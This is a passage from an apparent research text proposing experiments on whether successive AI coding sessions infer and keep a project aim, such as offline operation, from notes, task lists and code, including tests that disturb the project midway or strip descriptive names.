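Three versions of each of three parts give 27 combinations. With 20 fresh sessions for each combination, testing one model would take 540 runs, about a tenth of the number in the study by Zhu and colleagues. The fully neutral folder would show what the model builds by default, since a preference from training could be mistaken for an aim taken from the code. The experiment would also need neutral commit messages and no instruction file.

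The experiment would record which feature each session chooses to build and how it handles a decision that the existing code doesn't settle, such as whether to add currency conversion that needs a live connection. If sessions with only the offline code avoided that feature, or made it work without a connection, more often than sessions with the neutral folder, they would have inferred something like an aim. Finishing the half-written function would show only that they had picked up a task from the code.

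A longer experiment would run ten sessions in a row and disturb the project halfway, for example by adding a feature that breaks offline use. Later sessions should repair the damage if the goal persists, but spread it if they only copy nearby code. Researchers could then delete the notes, the task list or both, and see whether the repairs stop.

The code-only condition is hard to interpret because code contains words too. The next session can learn almost as much from a function named `save_for_offline` as from a line in the notes. To learn how much of the aim comes from the wording and how much from what the program does, the researchers could run this condition twice, once with descriptive names, comments and tests, and once with neutral names and no comments.
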